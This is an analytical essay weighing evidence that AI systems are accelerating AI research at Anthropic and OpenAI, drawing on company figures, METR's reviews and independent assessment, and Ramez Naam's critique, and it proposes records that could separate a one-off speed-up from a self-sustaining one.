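Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is the figure people quote most often. Total output could have risen fivefold or not at all, depending on how much of that code the engineers would have written anyway.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

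Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good as before and no wordier. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s, where s is the weight of coding in research. If s is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. But if half of the code is padding, the gain falls to 1.6 times, and if s is also only a fifth, it falls to 1.3 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, gives a lower estimate for the speed-up in research engineering, of 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times when it was written.

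In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This index bears more directly than a line count on the third component claim, that machines can do AI research with little human help. But suppose the 26% is a share of the time people would have needed. Even if Claude did its part instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If a company's research had doubled in speed, much of the gain would have to come from something else, such as AI's help with work that people lead.

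thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone leave the date wide open. If the share grows by the same number of percentage points each month, it reaches 90% in late November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve that started at 1%, it gets there in February. Either way, the calculation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to hand over than the trend implies.

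### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI had chosen this goal about a year earlier, with a deadline of September 2026, and it also took the measurements and declared that it had succeeded.

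The definition has no success rate, which makes it easier to meet. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal tasks that take two to four hours, so they must fail most tasks that take days. In more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that the agents did complete, a person had to step in. A human intern with that record could still be useful, but would need a lot of attention from someone senior. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it is making strong progress towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

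OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets its own thresholds for self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The top level, "Critical", required fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic has been checking for a doubling in the speed of progress. A threefold speed-up would therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's top one, so readers can't compare the companies' ratings without the definitions.

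### METR's criticism in May

METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated research. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR replied in May that the evidence didn't establish this.

Anthropic asked its staff how they used the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the answers, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It pointed out that much of the remaining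 evidence was private, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An outsider who checked only whether the two reached the same conclusion would not have learned that METR's agreement depended on other evidence.

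The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5 and covered the company's August report. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They also concluded that the public report understated the extent of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Two reviews are too few to prove a bias, but both times METR thought that Anthropic had understated AI's effect on research, which is the direction the company's interest would favor in a safety report.

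### What METR saw inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

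Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Featured Research* explains that METR takes no payment for risk assessments, so Anthropic didn't pay for this one. But METR needs access to the companies' models for its other work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred, though, since a doubled pace attracts investors and alarms regulators.

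METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for errors that the confidence interval doesn't cover, such as the index measuring the wrong thing.

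Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR later got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

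The result also depends on where the data are divided. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two estimates that Anthropic made when it announced Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, about two months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate comes almost entirely from one model. METR's estimate uses another half-year of data and is close to the first.

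That agreement suggests that the AECI moved to a steeper line in late 2025 and has stayed on it. If AI were making research continually faster, the line should keep getting steeper. But the confidence interval is easily wide enough to allow for a gradual rise in the slope. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its report.

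### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup wasn't caused by training with more computing power. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in the index. Compute could explain a steeper rise only if it had started growing faster, and METR could check for that because it had the company's figures on training compute.

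Even without those figures, outsiders can tell that the change would have had to be very large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. If the AECI responds in the same way, going from 15.5 points a year to 29 takes three extra doublings a year, so training compute would have had to grow about 40-fold a year instead of the usual fivefold.

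METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this number is very uncertain. The share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is better training methods, which can speed up progress even if people invent them without AI. For example, people developed reasoning models earlier, when AI could do little research. On three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, these models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

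Employees at Anthropic gave far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity isn't the company's. The polls and METR's estimate can both be right. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would go 1.7 times as fast, which is about the speed-up from AI that METR's estimate implies.

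The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Their explanation and METR's 80% may partly describe the same thing, though they seem to contradict each other. When a company spends ten times as much on running AI agents for its researchers, an economist can count the extra spending as an increase in inputs, while METR can count the agents' work as research done by AI. The difference matters for the fifth component claim, that the speed-up sustains itself, because an acceleration that requires ever more spending on agents will end when the spending stops growing.

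METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement still let METR reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, which they did. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

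McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

Even so, METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company announcement. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, because progress usually gets harder and depends on growing computing power. Most of the team changed their minds after seeing the data, though some disagreement remained.

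### Anthropic's statement in September

Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It also said that the model was far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that external testing supported this assessment.

METR, one of the outside testers, ran a preliminary evaluation on five tasks with ten business days of access (METR, 2026). METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said it wasn't trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. The external testing was therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement but gave it little support. METR learned much more when it could see the company's records.

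Anthropic's September statement doesn't contradict METR's November estimate, although headlines about a doubled pace suggest it does. Anthropic was asking whether AI alone had doubled the pace and kept it there. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total pace must reach 2.25 times the old one before AI alone has doubled it. METR's best estimate is below that, but its range goes up to 3. Based on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The numbers are uncertain enough that both her position and Anthropic's are defensible.

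### What AI does with the companies' own tasks

Naam is the most detailed critic of these claims. In his September essay, he used figures from OpenAI to argue that research inside an AI company is much harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. By November he had more data, because Google had published a similar chart and OpenAI had extended its own.

Naam calculates that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he corrected for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures of the AI's tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

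Part of the gap exists because METR's testers are new to each task. If that accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

A constant gap wouldn't be a strong argument against an intelligence explosion, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, AI improves by a factor of 33 in about a year and a half. Naam's stronger argument is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

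That could happen even if AI were improving quickly, because researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust it. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks of the same length each month.

| | Routine tasks | Success | Hard tasks | Success | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 90 | 60% | 10 | 20% | 56% |
| October | 50 | 80% | 50 | 30% | 55% |

The AI got better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate fell slightly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its researchers changed their habits this much. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show changes over time.

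### Whether these findings conflict

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, November | Pace of Anthropic's index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, September | Whether AI alone has doubled the pace for a sustained period | No |
| Anthropic staff, October | Their own productivity with AI | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's index, August | Share of research that Claude leads | 26% |
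| Naam, from OpenAI's data | Length of internal task that AI completes 80% of the time | 16 minutes |
| Naam, from Google's data | The same | 9 minutes |

Most of these results are compatible. A laboratory could work much faster with AI that reliably does only 16-minute tasks, if its researchers hand over hundreds of them a day and check the results. Anthropic told METR that it works roughly this way, with AI assisting people more than working alone, although fully autonomous contributions may soon play a larger role.

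The disagreement is about whether a faster rise in the index means faster progress in general. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. METR also warns, according to the article, that the index may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers work that a computer or a language model can grade. Naam's data suggest that gains on such tasks carry over only partly to messier work. If so, the acceleration in research ability is smaller than 1.9-fold, perhaps much smaller.

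Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR similarly lists reasons why the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's public one, even though OpenAI's researchers also have powerful AI. Either Anthropic uses AI much better than OpenAI does, or some of Anthropic's acceleration has causes specific to the company. The indexes differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

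Together, these records make it likely that AI has sped up AI research in at least one leading company, as the fourth component claim requires. The evidence for the third claim is weaker because people still direct most of the work. None of the published figures shows whether the speed-up can sustain itself.

### Records that would separate the two kinds of acceleration

A one-off acceleration happens when researchers get a better tool and work faster from then on. During its first year, it can look the same on an index as a self-sustaining acceleration. AI companies have, or could easily collect, records that would distinguish the two.

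| Record | One-off acceleration | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Progress with staff and computing power held fixed | Jumps, then levels off or slows | Each equal gain takes less time |
| Success on a random sample of research tasks | Rises for routine tasks and stalls for the rest | Rises for all kinds, including choosing experiments |
| Share of research computing that AI agents use | Progress slows when the share stops growing | Progress keeps accelerating |
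| Speed of teams with the newest model, compared with teams on the previous one | The advantage shrinks with each new model | The advantage stays large or grows |

The most useful record would directly measure how much AI helps to build better AI. A company could give one research team a fixed number of people and chips for a year, let it use every new model, and record how long each further gain in efficiency takes. Naam suspects that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace, and if he is right, this team would slow down.

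For the second, the company would have to draw tasks at random from everything its researchers did in a month, including tasks nobody would think to give an AI. It would keep the sample secret and test each new model on it. This would avoid the problem in the invented example, where researchers changed which tasks they handed over. The test would also show whether AI can choose good experiments, a skill that the third component claim requires and that a count of merged code doesn't measure.

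The share of OpenAI's computing that runs AI agents for the company's own coding recently grew 100-fold. Once it passes 1%, it can't grow 100-fold again, because a share can't exceed 100%. Any speed-up that came from this growth will therefore fade unless the agents become more efficient.

The last comparison would work best if the company randomly chose which teams had to wait a few weeks for a new model. METR's trials with programmers ran into trouble because people refused to work without AI, but these teams would only have to use last month's version. If its own uplift figures are right, the company would lose some research time, but it would get a measurement it could publish without revealing any of its training methods.
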